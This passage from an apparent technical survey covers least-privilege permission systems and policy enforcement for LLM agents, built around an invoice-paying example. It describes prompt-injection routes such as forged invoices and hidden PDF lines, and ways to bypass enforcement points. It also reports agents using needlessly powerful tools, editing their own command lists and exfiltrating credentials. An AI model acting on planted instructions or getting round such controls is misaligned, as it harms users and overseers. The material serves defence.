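Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, has a language model write a new policy for each request. The model receives the request, the tools' documentation, some example policies and whatever context the developer has marked as trusted. For each tool, the policy specifies whether the agent may use it, what pattern the arguments must match, and why. When a user asked for replies to urgent work emails, the policy let the agent send mail only from that user to addresses at the firm, with "urgent" in the subject, and forbade deletion. Ordinary code then compares every call with the patterns.

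It is hard to choose which context to trust. Tsai and Bagdasarian trusted the names of files and folders in their prototype. For the invoices, those names might reveal a supplier that the request doesn't mention, but suppliers usually name the files they send, so a forger could choose the name of a fake invoice. The model doesn't see the contents of the documents, so it cannot predict what a request will involve when the details are inside them. The paper's example is a request to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. The invoice folder has the same problem, so Conseca would have to allow any payee or forbid the payments.

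Another approach, PAuth, divides a request into pieces and derives a narrow permission from each. Surapani and colleagues point out that this division can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request can produce a piece broader than the user intended.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) is stricter about what the grant-writing model may read. The model sees only the user's authenticated request and the tool schemas, which are formal descriptions of each tool's name and arguments. If it could read the invoices, a planted sentence might get the forger's account into the grant, and every later check would then approve the payment. The model also doesn't see descriptions written by outside tool suppliers, because attackers can hide instructions in them too. The agent does see these descriptions and may be misled, but it can't turn them into permissions. ToolFence also overwrites some of the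 model's answers, such as whether a tool reads data or moves money, with values from a human-reviewed list.

The grant specifies where each argument must come from, to make up for information the model doesn't have. An attested value comes from the request or a trusted record. A derived value must appear in the output of a named tool during the current session. Arguments that don't affect authority are free. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to pay a stated amount to the recipient named in a particular bill. The amount is attested and the recipient is derived from the bill. If the agent follows an instruction in an unrelated message to use another account, the payment to that account fails even though the tool and the amount are right.

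The payee and the amount would both have to come from the invoices in the folder. This would stop a stray email from redirecting a payment, but it would not stop a forged invoice in the folder, because the forger's account number would come from the permitted source. The model also has to set a limit on the number of payments without being given the number of invoices. If the limit is too low, bills go unpaid, and if it is too high, the agent can make payments that nobody asked for.

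Isolation can also cause the model to leave out whole steps. Li and colleagues describe an email reply that needs a particular attachment from the user's cloud storage. Finding the right file could require searching and looking through several others, but the model may not have included a search in the grant. These drawbacks are acceptable for payments, because an omitted step causes a refusal that somebody can correct, while a forged account in the grant could go unnoticed.

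*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the same precaution to coding agents. Its system, CapScope, uses a prediction of the permissions a task will need as a ceiling for the whole task, set before any code repository text or tool output is available. When the agent later delegates work, the permissions it proposes for the sub-agent must fall within that ceiling.

### Which source may fill which field

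*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, a prototype that assigns every field of a grant to one of four sources. The last column of the table applies this scheme to the folder.

| Source | What it may supply | What it supplies for the folder |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Goal, chosen files, permitted destinations, approvals | The folder and the instruction to pay, but no payees |
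| Workflow instructions | The procedure | Read each invoice, then pay it |
| Tool schemas | The available calls and the scope of their credentials | A payment call with a payee and an amount |
| Runtime environment | Values observed during the run | The text of the invoices |

Each field in a grant may be filled only from the source assigned to it. Zheng and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and open one issue in a named GitHub repository. The PDFs can contribute text to the issue but cannot determine the repository. A language model proposes the grant and must identify the words in the user's request from which it copied the repository's name. A checker that contains no language model verifies this and refuses the call if the request doesn't contain those words. A hidden line in a PDF that names an attacker's repository therefore cannot change where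 the issue is opened. The same check catches the error if the agent mistakes a table heading for the repository's name.

The user's request also sets the limits of the grant, and later steps may only narrow them. The model can propose fewer destinations or a smaller budget than the user authorised, but it cannot add a destination or extend an approval, whatever the other sources contain. The same rule applies when an agent delegates to a sub-agent.

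Zheng and colleagues tested the separation by replaying recorded events from several benchmarks. When they merged the four sources into one trusted source, the checker accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused. This is good evidence that keeping the sources separate matters, but the test involved no attacker trying to get text labelled as the user's own. They leave that for future work.

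In the folder example, IntentCap would refuse every payment because only the user can supply destinations, which include payees, and the user named none. The user would have to list the payees or, perhaps, authorise a rule for selecting them, such as "suppliers in our records". The forged invoice would go unpaid, but so would the genuine ones until the user did this.

### Permissions predicted by a classifier

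*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, published in September 2026 by the independent researcher Halil Burak Noyan, tests a classifier, which is a model trained to sort inputs into fixed categories. The classifier reads a task description and gives each of 15 permissions a confidence score for whether the task needs it. The software grants a permission if its score passes a threshold and neither the limits on the department nor the company's prohibitions rule it out. Riskier permissions have higher thresholds. According to the companion paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), reading a database requires high confidence, while reading the company wiki requires less, so that common tasks still work.

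The data consists of 600 invented task descriptions for a fictional company with six departments. Each description is labelled with the fewest permissions the task needs. Noyan trained the classifier, a version of RoBERTa-large, on 500 descriptions and tested it on the other 100. RoBERTa-large is a language model small enough for a company to run on its own computers. Noyan compared the classifier with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six examples in its prompt, and with a simple method based on word frequencies. In the table, precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the 15 types.

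| Method | Tasks given an unneeded permission | Tasks denied a needed permission | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% | 0.765 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% | 0.842 |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% | 0.897 |

Before the experiments, Noyan decided that a model would be fit for real use only if fewer than 10% of tasks lacked a needed permission and precision was at least 0.90. Neither language model met both conditions at any of the six threshold settings. Stricter thresholds raised RoBERTa-large's precision to 0.915, but 21% of tasks still lacked a needed permission. With 100 test tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between about 14% and 30%, so sampling error is unlikely to explain why the model missed the 10% limit.

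At the stricter thresholds, three permissions accounted for 58% of the unneeded grants, and one of them, reading the database, accounted for 25%. A company could put those three under fixed rules. The wrongful denials were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions, so no single rule would fix them. When Noyan simulated a fixed allowlist for external email, the share of tasks lacking a needed permission fell only from 21% to 18%.

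Adding the classifier raised the share of standing permissions removed, weighted by risk, from 27.9% with department limits alone to 84.4%. But this figure also counts needed permissions that the classifier wrongly withheld, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. Surapani and colleagues complain that the field has no agreed way to evaluate least privilege, and they want researchers to measure false denials, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. Noyan's standard is a useful start because it can reveal failures, as it did with this system.

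An attacker who can alter the task description can make the classifier grant more permissions. This could happen if software wrote the description from an incoming email. Both papers therefore treat the classifier as one safeguard among several. Given the folder request, a classifier of this kind might correctly predict that the agent needs permission to read files and make payments. But its output can't specify a payee, an amount or a number of payments, so the grant would let the agent pay anybody.

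### Permissions computed from the application

Many applications already divide their functions into OAuth scopes, and official documentation lists the operations that each scope allows. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, compute grants from these lists. If every operation allowed by one scope is also allowed by another, their system, MiniScope, places the first below the second in a hierarchy. The agent then submits a plan of the calls it wants to make, and a solver looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan:

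minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), with at least one selected scope covering each call

Here x(v) is 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and the cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. MiniScope needs the solver because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 operations can be authorised in more than one way, so choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately may not give the smallest total. MiniScope asks the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already have.

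The method finds excess permissions that people and models miss. When Zhu and colleagues gave language models the same plans and lists, the commercial models found the best answer 70–83% of the time and the open models 20–34%. The solver also found that six real connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised only reading mail, which required 32 operations, but its permissions covered 50, including changing and deleting mail.

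MiniScope computes the least permission for the agent's plan, which may not be the least permission for the task. The two can differ even without an attacker. The June 2026 study by Yang and colleagues found that many models choose needlessly powerful tools, especially when those tools skip a safety check or carry higher authority. Qwen3-8B used such tools in 87.1% and 83.5% of those scenarios, respectively, but in only 37.4% of those where the tool affected more users or systems. The larger Qwen3.5-397B showed the same pattern at lower rates. If a model needlessly plans to use an administrator's tool, MiniScope's solver will find the smallest scope that permits it, and the user will receive a request that appears carefully limited.

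A task may also have no single smallest grant. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the published permissions for Google's services and for Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's office and cloud services. Xu looked for tasks with several sufficient grants, none of which could be reduced without blocking the task. This occurred in 29.8–33.3% of the Microsoft tasks, depending on the type of authorisation, and in 3.2% of tasks built from Google's groups of related operations. Xu generated the tasks from the permission tables, so the rates in everyday work may differ.

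One of these tasks was reading basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data service. One sufficient scope allows 286 operations, including changes to data. Another is read-only but allows 565 operations across many more services. A solver that picks the scope with the fewest operations, the measure Zhu and colleagues use, would choose the one that can change data for a task that only reads. The solver can use other weights, but somebody has to decide whether broad read access is worse than narrow write access. Xu suggests showing the alternatives to the person who approves the grant.

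MiniScope could produce a complete grant for the folder, because a plan can include payments whose details depend on an earlier step. But the grant would allow more than the task needs, because the smallest scope a bank offers for payments typically covers every payee. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope doesn't stop an attacker from changing the arguments of a call within an approved scope.

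### Who may widen the grant during the run

If the grant starts tight, somebody has to add the payments once the agent has read the invoices. Shi and colleagues designed Progent around this moment. A model writes the first policy from the request and the list of tools, and for the folder this might permit only opening the invoices. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy may need to change, without seeing the result of the call. Only if the answer is yes does a model read the result and propose a new policy. It may have been deceived by then, so a solver compares the new policy P′ with the old policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

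A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change requires approval if it allows any call that the old policy refused. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The email asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted on Slack, so the policy has to expand to allow reading mail and posting the summary. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. Permission to send email would be another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

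In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, only 6% of policy updates were expansions. Paying the invoices in the folder would be less convenient, because each payment would be an expansion unless someone approved them in a batch. Progent can also handle expansions automatically, but refusing them all would leave every invoice unpaid, and approving them all would let the agent pay the forged ones.

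In MiniScope, the user decides only which scopes to approve. This helps against a planted instruction to delete an email, because deletion requires a scope the user hasn't approved. The agent could still pay a forged invoice, because the user has to approve the payment scope for genuine invoices and that scope also covers forged ones.

ToolFence can let a second language model decide whether to approve the exact call that the agent wants to add. If the reviewer approves, the agent must propose the call again, and the ordinary checks apply. This is useful for a file search that was left out by mistake. It is much less reassuring for a payment, because the account number comes from an agent that has read the invoices, and the reviewer can't tell from the number alone whether it belongs to a forger.

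*TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid widening altogether. Before the agent reads anything, a model writes a contract that lists the permitted actions, the required steps, the evidence that may supply missing values and the signs that the task is complete. An ordinary program checks the contract before it takes effect. If a user asks the agent to find a project's owner and send them a report, the contract leaves the recipient blank and specifies which search may fill it in. The search result can't add an action, another recipient or an extra use. After each action, TraceGrant checks that the tool did what the contract authorised, so the agent can't report a failed payment as complete. However, the guarantee depends on the evidence being genuine, and a forged invoice in the folder could undermine it. Liao and colleagues state that an attacker may have poisoned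 a document that the contract accepts.

None of these systems can determine from the folder alone whether the firm owes the money, because that information is in the firm's supplier and purchase records or in somebody's memory. The safest arrangement is to split the job into two runs. The first run can read the folder but has no payment tool, and it produces a list of suppliers, invoice numbers and amounts. A program matches this list against the firm's records and takes the account numbers from those records. A member of staff deals with anything that doesn't match and confirms the rest. The second run receives a separate grant for each confirmed payment. Silverlock's rule that permissions may never grow within a run would allow this if the second run receives only the confirmed list, not the invoices.

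## The policy service that decides each call

Suppose the firm has confirmed the £420 invoice and issued a grant for paying it. When the assistant proposes the payment, the call goes to the enforcement point, which every tool call must pass through. The enforcement point holds the call while it queries the policy service, then forwards or refuses the call. The policy service applies the rules and returns a decision, but has no connection to the bank. This separation lets the firm change a rule without changing the agent or its tools, and lets one policy service serve many enforcement points.

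AgentCore Policy, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), works this way. It became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Its enforcement point is a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools, and its policy service is called the policy engine. Agents call the gateway using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for finding and using tools.

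### From a tool call to a decision

Each call arrives with a signed token that identifies the caller. As AWS's *Policy Overview* explains, the gateway combines the token and the call into one request for the policy engine. The table shows the request for the invoice, with invented values.

| Part of the request | Where the gateway gets it | Value for the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The caller's identity in the token | accounts-assistant |
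| Tags | Other statements in the token | run: invoice-run-12 |
| Action | The tool name in the call | BankTool__send_payment |
| Resource | The gateway itself | accounts-gateway |
| Context | The arguments in the call | payee: supplier-0117, amount: 420 |

The model chose the tool and the arguments but had no part in writing the token, a distinction that AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* also makes. A rule can rely on a statement in the token, because the model can't invent or change it, but must constrain the arguments.

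AgentCore evaluates the request against its policies, whose order doesn't matter. *AgentCap* runs seven checks in sequence before it issues a token. It confirms that the agent isn't sandboxed and that the tool is in the catalogue, then applies the policy's conditions on the payee, the declared purpose, the trust score, the prerequisites and the exclusion groups. A call must pass all seven, so their order can affect only which reason the agent receives for a refusal.

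AgentCore's policy engine returns either allow or deny. A policy service can also require approval, but it then has to store the call until someone decides. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe a system that can return all three decisions, built at their employer, the data company Redpanda. If one rule permits a payment and another requires approval after hours, the stricter rule applies. The enforcement point stores the call, sends nothing to the bank and refuses the payment if nobody decides before a deadline. The published prototype can hold a call, but only Redpanda's private production system can resume it after approval.

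Every decision also needs a log entry. *AgentCap* creates the entry in the same branch of code that makes the decision, so a programmer can't forget to log a refusal or log details that don't match the decision. The entry for a refusal records the agent, the permission it asked for and the exact reason. For an approved payment, an investigator can use the token's audit reference to find the entry. AgentCore also logs its decisions, and its log-only mode records refusals without enforcing them.

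Designers disagree about how much to tell the model after a refusal. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* shows the error "Tool call not allowed due to policy enforcement", followed by a brief cause, for example that no policy applies. *AgentCap* returns the exact reason. Millstone and colleagues' system returns only a failure, without policy names or reasons.

Explaining why a call was refused helps an honest assistant correct its request, but it also helps an attacker who controls the assistant work out the rules. An unexplained refusal, however, looks like an ordinary outage, and in the experiment with staged tool errors, such failures led some models to turn to more powerful tools. For payments, a sensible compromise is to tell the model which check failed but record the permitted values only in the log.

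### A policy in Cedar

AgentCore's rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for authorisation. This policy, adapted from AWS's example for refunds, permits the invoice payment:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"BankTool__send_payment",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"accounts-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("run") &&
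  principal.getTag("run") == "invoice-run-12" &&
  context.input.payee == "supplier-0117" &&
  context.input.amount == 420
};
```

The first word makes this a permission; a prohibition would begin with "forbid". The next three lines set its scope. The caller must have an OAuth identity, the call must be to the payment tool, and it must arrive through the accounts gateway, whose real identifier would be longer. The block after "when" adds conditions, and && means that all of them must hold. Its first line checks that the token has a run label, and the second checks that the label matches this run. The last two lines fix the payee and the amount, so a call for £42,000 fails the final condition.

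Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits. If the policy above were the engine's only one, the assistant couldn't read its mail or delete a record either. A prohibition also overrides any number of permissions. For example, a rule forbidding payments to suppliers on hold would block the £420 payment even though the policy above allows it. A manager can therefore add a prohibition without first finding every permission it affects.

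The policy above names one invoice, and an AgentCore engine holds at most 1,000 policies. So for everyday use, the firm could write one reusable policy that compares the payee in the call with the payee named in the token. The program that issues the token would then set the payee for each run, and the model still couldn't change it.

Rego, the language of the open-source Open Policy Agent, is a common alternative to Cedar. A Rego policy can return results other than allow or deny, such as "ask for approval" or a list of reasons, and it can fetch information from other services while it runs. These features suit complicated rules but make them harder to analyse. Cedar also automatically refuses requests by default and lets prohibitions override permissions, whereas a Rego author has to write both behaviours into the policy and could forget to.

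Cedar considers only the current request, so it would allow the assistant to make the same £420 payment twice. Dogwood, a language that AWS open-sourced in August 2026, can also consider earlier calls, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that a Dogwood rule can require approval before a transfer or block an action after a set number of uses in a session. Existing Cedar policies remain valid in Dogwood.

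These rules depend on a session label that the calling software, not the gateway, has to generate and send with every call. If the engine has a history rule and the label is missing, the call fails. A new label would presumably start a new history, so ordinary code should choose the label, and the model should not be able to change it.

The enforcement point also needs a rule for when it can't get a decision from the policy service. For payments, it should refuse, because the firm can correct a late payment more easily than a wrong one. AWS warns that a gateway without permission to consult the policy engine will deny every tool call, even if a policy permits it. The sample settings in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* also turn off the option to let calls through when Google's policy engine fails. The drawback of refusing is that one broken service can stop all of a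 firm's agents.

### Finding mistakes before a policy takes effect

Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier requests, so software such as AWS's Cedar Analysis can convert a policy into a logical formula and prove facts about every possible request. In one of AWS's examples, a refund rule requires a customer to be in both the Gold and Platinum tiers. Its author meant "or" but wrote "and", so the rule can never permit anything. Another rule allows a discount if the order is for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100, which covers every order.

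Some mistakes appear only when rules interact. AWS describes one rule that permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers and another that forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. Each makes sense alone, but together they block every Gold refund. When someone attaches policies to a gateway, AgentCore checks for such conflicts and rejects the change if it finds one.

The tool can also compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, an edit adds a condition to an exception. The exception then applies less often, so the policy permits more, including an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old version refused. A reviewer could easily miss this because adding a condition seems to make the policy stricter.

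AgentCap's analyser examines which permissions an agent can hold at the same time. The customer-service policy has 8 permissions, which form 28 pairs, six of them forbidden. The banking policy has 11 permissions and 55 pairs, nine of them forbidden. A policy with 100 permissions would have 4,950 pairs, too many for most people to check by hand. The analyser also found that conflicting rules had made the delete_customer permission unreachable. After the developers corrected a similar conflict in the banking policy, the analyser confirmed that the agent could still carry out all six of that policy's declared tasks.

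Neither tool can check whether a policy matches what the firm wants. If somebody types 4200 instead of 420 in the invoice policy, the policy is still valid Cedar with no contradiction, but it would permit a payment ten times too large. Someone who knows the invoice therefore still has to check the amount. Millstone and colleagues say that static checks can find bad rules but can't establish what the organisation intended.

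### Every effect must pass the enforcement point

All of this works only if every action passes the enforcement point before it reaches a real system, a condition Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation. If the assistant has another way to pay, even a well-written Cedar policy can't stop that payment.

A general shell tool, which runs whatever command the model writes, is the easiest way to break the condition. The enforcement point receives a request for a permitted tool, with a line of text as its argument. That line might list the files in a folder, or it might start a program that contacts the bank using a key saved on the same computer. The bank would receive a valid payment request, and nobody would have checked the payee or the amount. A rule that searches the command for forbidden words could miss this, because Cedar's pattern matching has only simple wildcards and a command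 can be written in too many ways to list.

An open network path causes the same problem without a shell. A program the agent controls can bypass the gateway if it can reach the bank directly and has a working key. The firm should therefore keep the bank key at the enforcement point, where Millstone and colleagues keep theirs, so that direct requests lack valid credentials. It should also block the agent's other network connections, because sending confidential data to an outside server doesn't require a bank key. Work that needs a shell can run on an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

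Commercial products leave gaps too. AgentCore applies its policies only to MCP tools. MCP servers can also offer resources, such as documents, and prompts, which are prepared instructions. The gateway always lets an agent retrieve both without a policy check. If the firm offered its invoices as resources, the assistant could read all of them.

AgentCore also hides any tool that its policies would never allow the agent to use. AWS argues that the model can't try to use a tool it hasn't been shown. This helps, but Millstone and colleagues note that hiding a tool isn't enough if the agent can still call it. AgentCore therefore checks the calls too. The gateway may still refuse a call to a listed tool, because it can't check the arguments until the agent makes the call.

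Millstone and colleagues' enforcement point can also remove records or fields from a tool's response before they reach the model, but only if it has a description of the response's fields. They cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source MCP servers declared their output format. For the rest, somebody has to write the description and keep it up to date.

There is good evidence that such a boundary prevents more failures than instructions alone when the condition holds. Millstone and colleagues gave four models 71 tasks on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two workplace systems for tracking issues and requests. They counted a trial as a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. The models failed in 57.6% of trials with six data-handling rules in the prompt, and in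 0.2% with the same prompt plus the enforcement point. When the researchers gave each family of similar tasks equal weight, the failure rate fell by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

The prompt rules mostly changed what the models wrote in their final answers. Exact protected values appeared in 27.5% of answers without the rules and 3.7% with them, but the models still received protected data, which should never have reached them, in more than half of the trials.

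The boundary also reduced the share of tasks completed from 79.1% to 60.9%. This drop doesn't show how much the boundary would affect ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks in which the policy should intervene. Only five of the 71 tasks were supposed to pass unchanged, and the scoring counted forbidden operations as unfinished work.

Some information still escaped through permitted calls. In four of 1,065 trials with the full set of controls, the agent worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the organisation's usual address format. In another trial, an agent ran permitted searches on a hidden email field with narrower and narrower filters and learned about the field's contents from the number of matches. The same could happen with the firm's supplier records, and checking each call separately won't prevent it.

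### A gateway or a check inside the agent

AWS argues for checking calls at a gateway, outside both the agent and its tools. Checks written into each tool are more robust than instructions in a prompt, but they become hard to audit once a firm has many tools. With a gateway, a security team can examine one set of rules that applies to every connected agent, whatever software the agent uses.

A demonstration published on the technology site HackerNoon puts the enforcement point inside the agent's program. The developer modified OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to consult a Cedar service immediately before it runs each tool. If the service refuses, the model receives the reason and sometimes a hint about what would be allowed, so the agent can change its plan, ask for approval or give up. The post argues that a permission checked only once, before work starts, can't govern an agent that keeps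 revising its plan.

That argument is right about one-time permissions, but it doesn't apply to a gateway, which also checks every call and can return a reason. A better argument for the inside check is that many tools never use the network, so a gateway may have nothing to intercept when an agent edits a file or runs a command on its own computer.

The weakness of an inside check is that it runs on the same machine as the agent it restricts. In the OpenClaw demonstration, a separate service makes the decision, but the agent's program has to request and obey it. An agent that could edit that program could remove the check, much as Amp could edit the list of commands it was allowed to run. Developers also have to build the check again for each agent framework. Strands Agents, another toolkit for building agents, has its own way of using Cedar. It refuses all tools if it can't identify the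 caller, according to Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies*.

The gateway is the better choice for the £420 invoice because it can hold the bank key, so an assistant that avoids the gateway can't pay. If the assistant had the key itself, it could skip an inside check and still pay. Local tools need the inside check, preferably on a machine where the agent can't alter the program that performs it. Many firms will need both, as in Silverlock's design, which has one enforcement point in the software and another in the network.

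### Fixed rules or a language model as judge

Google offers a policy service that uses a language model to judge an agent's proposed tool calls. Its semantic governance policies, in preview in November 2026, are rules in plain English, such as a ban on automatic refunds above $75. Google Cloud explains that a gateway intercepts the response from the agent's model before it reaches the agent. The judging model receives the proposed tool call with the user's request, the conversation so far, the list of tools and the firm's rules. It checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules. If either check fails, the gateway replaces the call with a refusal and an explanation.

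Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes Google's example of a finance team's agent whose only rule is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses. The judge lets the agent email them to the controller but not to an outside investor. The agent then reads a document containing hidden instructions to delete some drafts. No rule covers deletion, but the judge blocks it because the user didn't ask for it.

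Fixed rules handle that last kind of case poorly. A Cedar policy that lists all the firm's suppliers would not stop a payment to the wrong one, but a judge that reads the request might. The judge could also apply a rule such as "pay only for work that somebody has confirmed", which is hard to express as a comparison between fields.

The same flexibility makes the judge unreliable. Deepti Sehrawat, a Google software engineer quoted by Help Net Security, said the verdicts "may vary" because they come from a language model. The firm can't prove beforehand what the judge will decide about every request, which Cedar Analysis can do for a fixed policy. The judge also reads the conversation, which may include text from a forged invoice, so an attacker could try to mislead the judge as well as the agent. The judge doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece as the model writes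 them, so the agent has to call its model without streaming.

Fixed rules are also much faster than a language-model judge. AgentCap's median times for issuing and verifying a token add up to about 0.15 milliseconds. Checking a chain of three delegations takes a little longer, but every enforcement path measured took less than 0.2 milliseconds. A policy service on another computer would add the time to send the request and receive the answer. A language-model judge adds a model call and a charge for the text it processes.

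Millstone and colleagues tested a different kind of model judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each message from an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Failures occurred in 58.6% of trials, compared with none when the enforcement point controlled the tools, and the reviews required 930 extra model calls. But the reviewer saw only what the agent wrote after its tools had run, when the data had already reached the model and any change had been made. The result is strong evidence against reviewing after the tools have run, but provides little evidence about Google's judge, which acts before the call.

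The two approaches can be combined. In AgentCore, people can write a rule in English, which a language model translates into Cedar once. Cedar Analysis checks the translation before anyone uses it. Since June 2026, AgentCore policies can also use results from Guardrails, a service that detects prompt injection and sensitive information, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). Guardrails may produce a wrong score, but a fixed rule determines what happens at each score.

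Google recommends using its judge alongside other controls. For payments, the firm should put the payee and the £420 limit in fixed rules. The judge should be able to refuse calls that those rules allow, but never approve calls that they refuse. A wrong verdict could then delay a genuine payment but couldn't authorise one for £42,000. Numerical limits, such as the $75 limit in Google's own example, belong in fixed rules because comparing two numbers doesn't require a language model.

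## Allowlists, argument limits and rate limits

The simplest fixed rule is an allowlist of tools, but it doesn't restrict how the agent uses them. In an example from Li and colleagues, the allowlist includes the payment tool send_money, and the model can choose any recipient.

The firm can narrow the permission one limit at a time.

| Limit | Setting for the invoice | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|
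| Tool | Read mail, invoices and supplier records; send money | Deleting the ledger entry |
| Resource | The account for paying suppliers | A payment out of the payroll account |
| Argument values | At most £420 | A payment of £42,000 |
| Source of an argument | Payee's account from the firm's records or the user's request | £420 to an account number found only on the invoice |
| Number of calls | One payment | A second £420 after a lost confirmation |
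| Total amount | £420 for the whole run | Part-payments that add up to more than £420 |
| Time | 30 seconds | A payment the next morning with a leftover permission |
| Forbidden combinations | No run may both edit supplier records and send money | Changing the supplier's account number, then paying it |

Some rows overlap when there is only one invoice. The total adds nothing while the run can make only one payment, and the last row matters only if somebody later gives the assistant a tool for editing supplier records. Such a tool would defeat the fourth row, because the assistant could write a forger's account number into the records and then use that number for the payment.

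Li and colleagues added limits in a similar order and counted how many of 285 unauthorised calls each one stopped. Limiting the tool stopped 31, and checking the source of the arguments stopped another 23. Requiring each call to come at the right stage of the task stopped 113 more, and a budget on uses stopped a further 113. The last five got through. None of the 227 legitimate calls failed. The researchers had added out-of-order and repeated calls to the set themselves, so the counts mostly reflect that mix and can't be used to rank the limits, but they do show that each limit catches calls the others miss.

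### Checking where an argument came from

The fourth limit is the most complex to implement. In *AgentCap*, the policy's author labels sources as trusted or untrusted before any run. Trusted sources are the user's request and selected fields that the application controls, such as the account number in a supplier record. Free text that tools return, such as the body of an email or an invoice, is untrusted. The author also marks the payee as an argument that must come from a trusted source.

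During the run, AgentCap records which values came from which source. Suppose the invoice shows an account ending 5512, and the model proposes paying it. The engine searches the recorded values and finds 5512 only in the invoice, so it refuses. If the member of staff had written "pay £420 to the account ending 5512", the engine would also find the number in the request and allow the payment. AgentCap checks only whether a trusted source supports the value, so it doesn't block a payment just because an untrusted document also contains the account number.

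The check depends on good labelling, and some of the attacks that still succeeded in AgentCap's tests used values from fields that nobody had labelled. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a stricter default that treats a value with no identifiable source as hostile. It also graphs which call supplied each argument, and treats a value that passed through two or more untrusted retrievals in a row as a sign of an attack. An email that sends the assistant to a web page for the account number would fit that pattern.

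Values also get combined, for example when the assistant builds a payment reference from a supplier's name and an invoice number. *PACT*, the system in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026), uses this rule for two values with sources O₁ and O₂ and trust levels τ₁ and τ₂:

sources = O₁ ∪ O₂,  trust = min(τ₁, τ₂)

The result keeps every source and takes the lower trust level, so mixing an untrusted value with a trusted one can't clean it.

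An agent can take the wrong value from a trusted source. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to their manager. The agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. Nobody has attacked the agent, and the directory is trusted, so a check on the source passes. The accounts assistant could likewise take the wrong supplier's account from the firm's own records.

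Their system, IntentFlow, also compares the value with what the user authorised, using a hand-made directory that translates phrases such as "my manager" into an address. On 50 test cases of this kind, a check on sources alone allowed all 50 wrong calls and IntentFlow allowed none. The researchers wrote the cases and gave IntentFlow a correct statement of what each user wanted, which a real system would have to work out. The result is therefore good evidence that the two checks differ, but weak evidence of how well IntentFlow would work in an office. IntentFlow also treats any fragment of the request as something the user wrote, so a request that mentions manager@company.com also authorises ager@company.com.

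Neither check helps when someone deceives the user. The five calls that got past all of Li and colleagues' limits came from one task, in which the request itself gave the attacker's account as the user's new landlord's. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a similar problem in *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026). In an internal exercise, a researcher persuaded an employee to run a prompt that included an instruction to send login credentials outside the company. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeats. Because the instruction came from the user, Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have stopped this.

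### Following data through the whole run

AgentCap checks particular arguments when the agent makes a call. But a forged invoice can influence a run without supplying any argument, for instance by causing the model to pay a genuine supplier that nobody asked it to pay. Information-flow control addresses this by labelling data and carrying the labels through everything the agent does.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, a Microsoft system that gives each piece of data one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. The model's output takes the most restrictive labels of everything in its context, because nobody can tell which parts of the context influenced it. A policy can then require that any call with real consequences come from a trusted context.

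On its own, this rule would stop most useful work. Once the assistant had read an invoice, its whole context would be untrusted and it could pay nobody. Fides therefore keeps the invoice out of the context. It stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to other tools. The payment would go like this:

1. The assistant fetches the invoice, and Fides stores the text under a name such as invoice_0.
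2. The assistant asks a second model, which has no tools, whether invoice_0 is a bill for £420. That model can answer only yes or no.
3. The assistant reads the answer. The policy accepts it, although it came from an untrusted document, because a yes or no carries a single bit of information.
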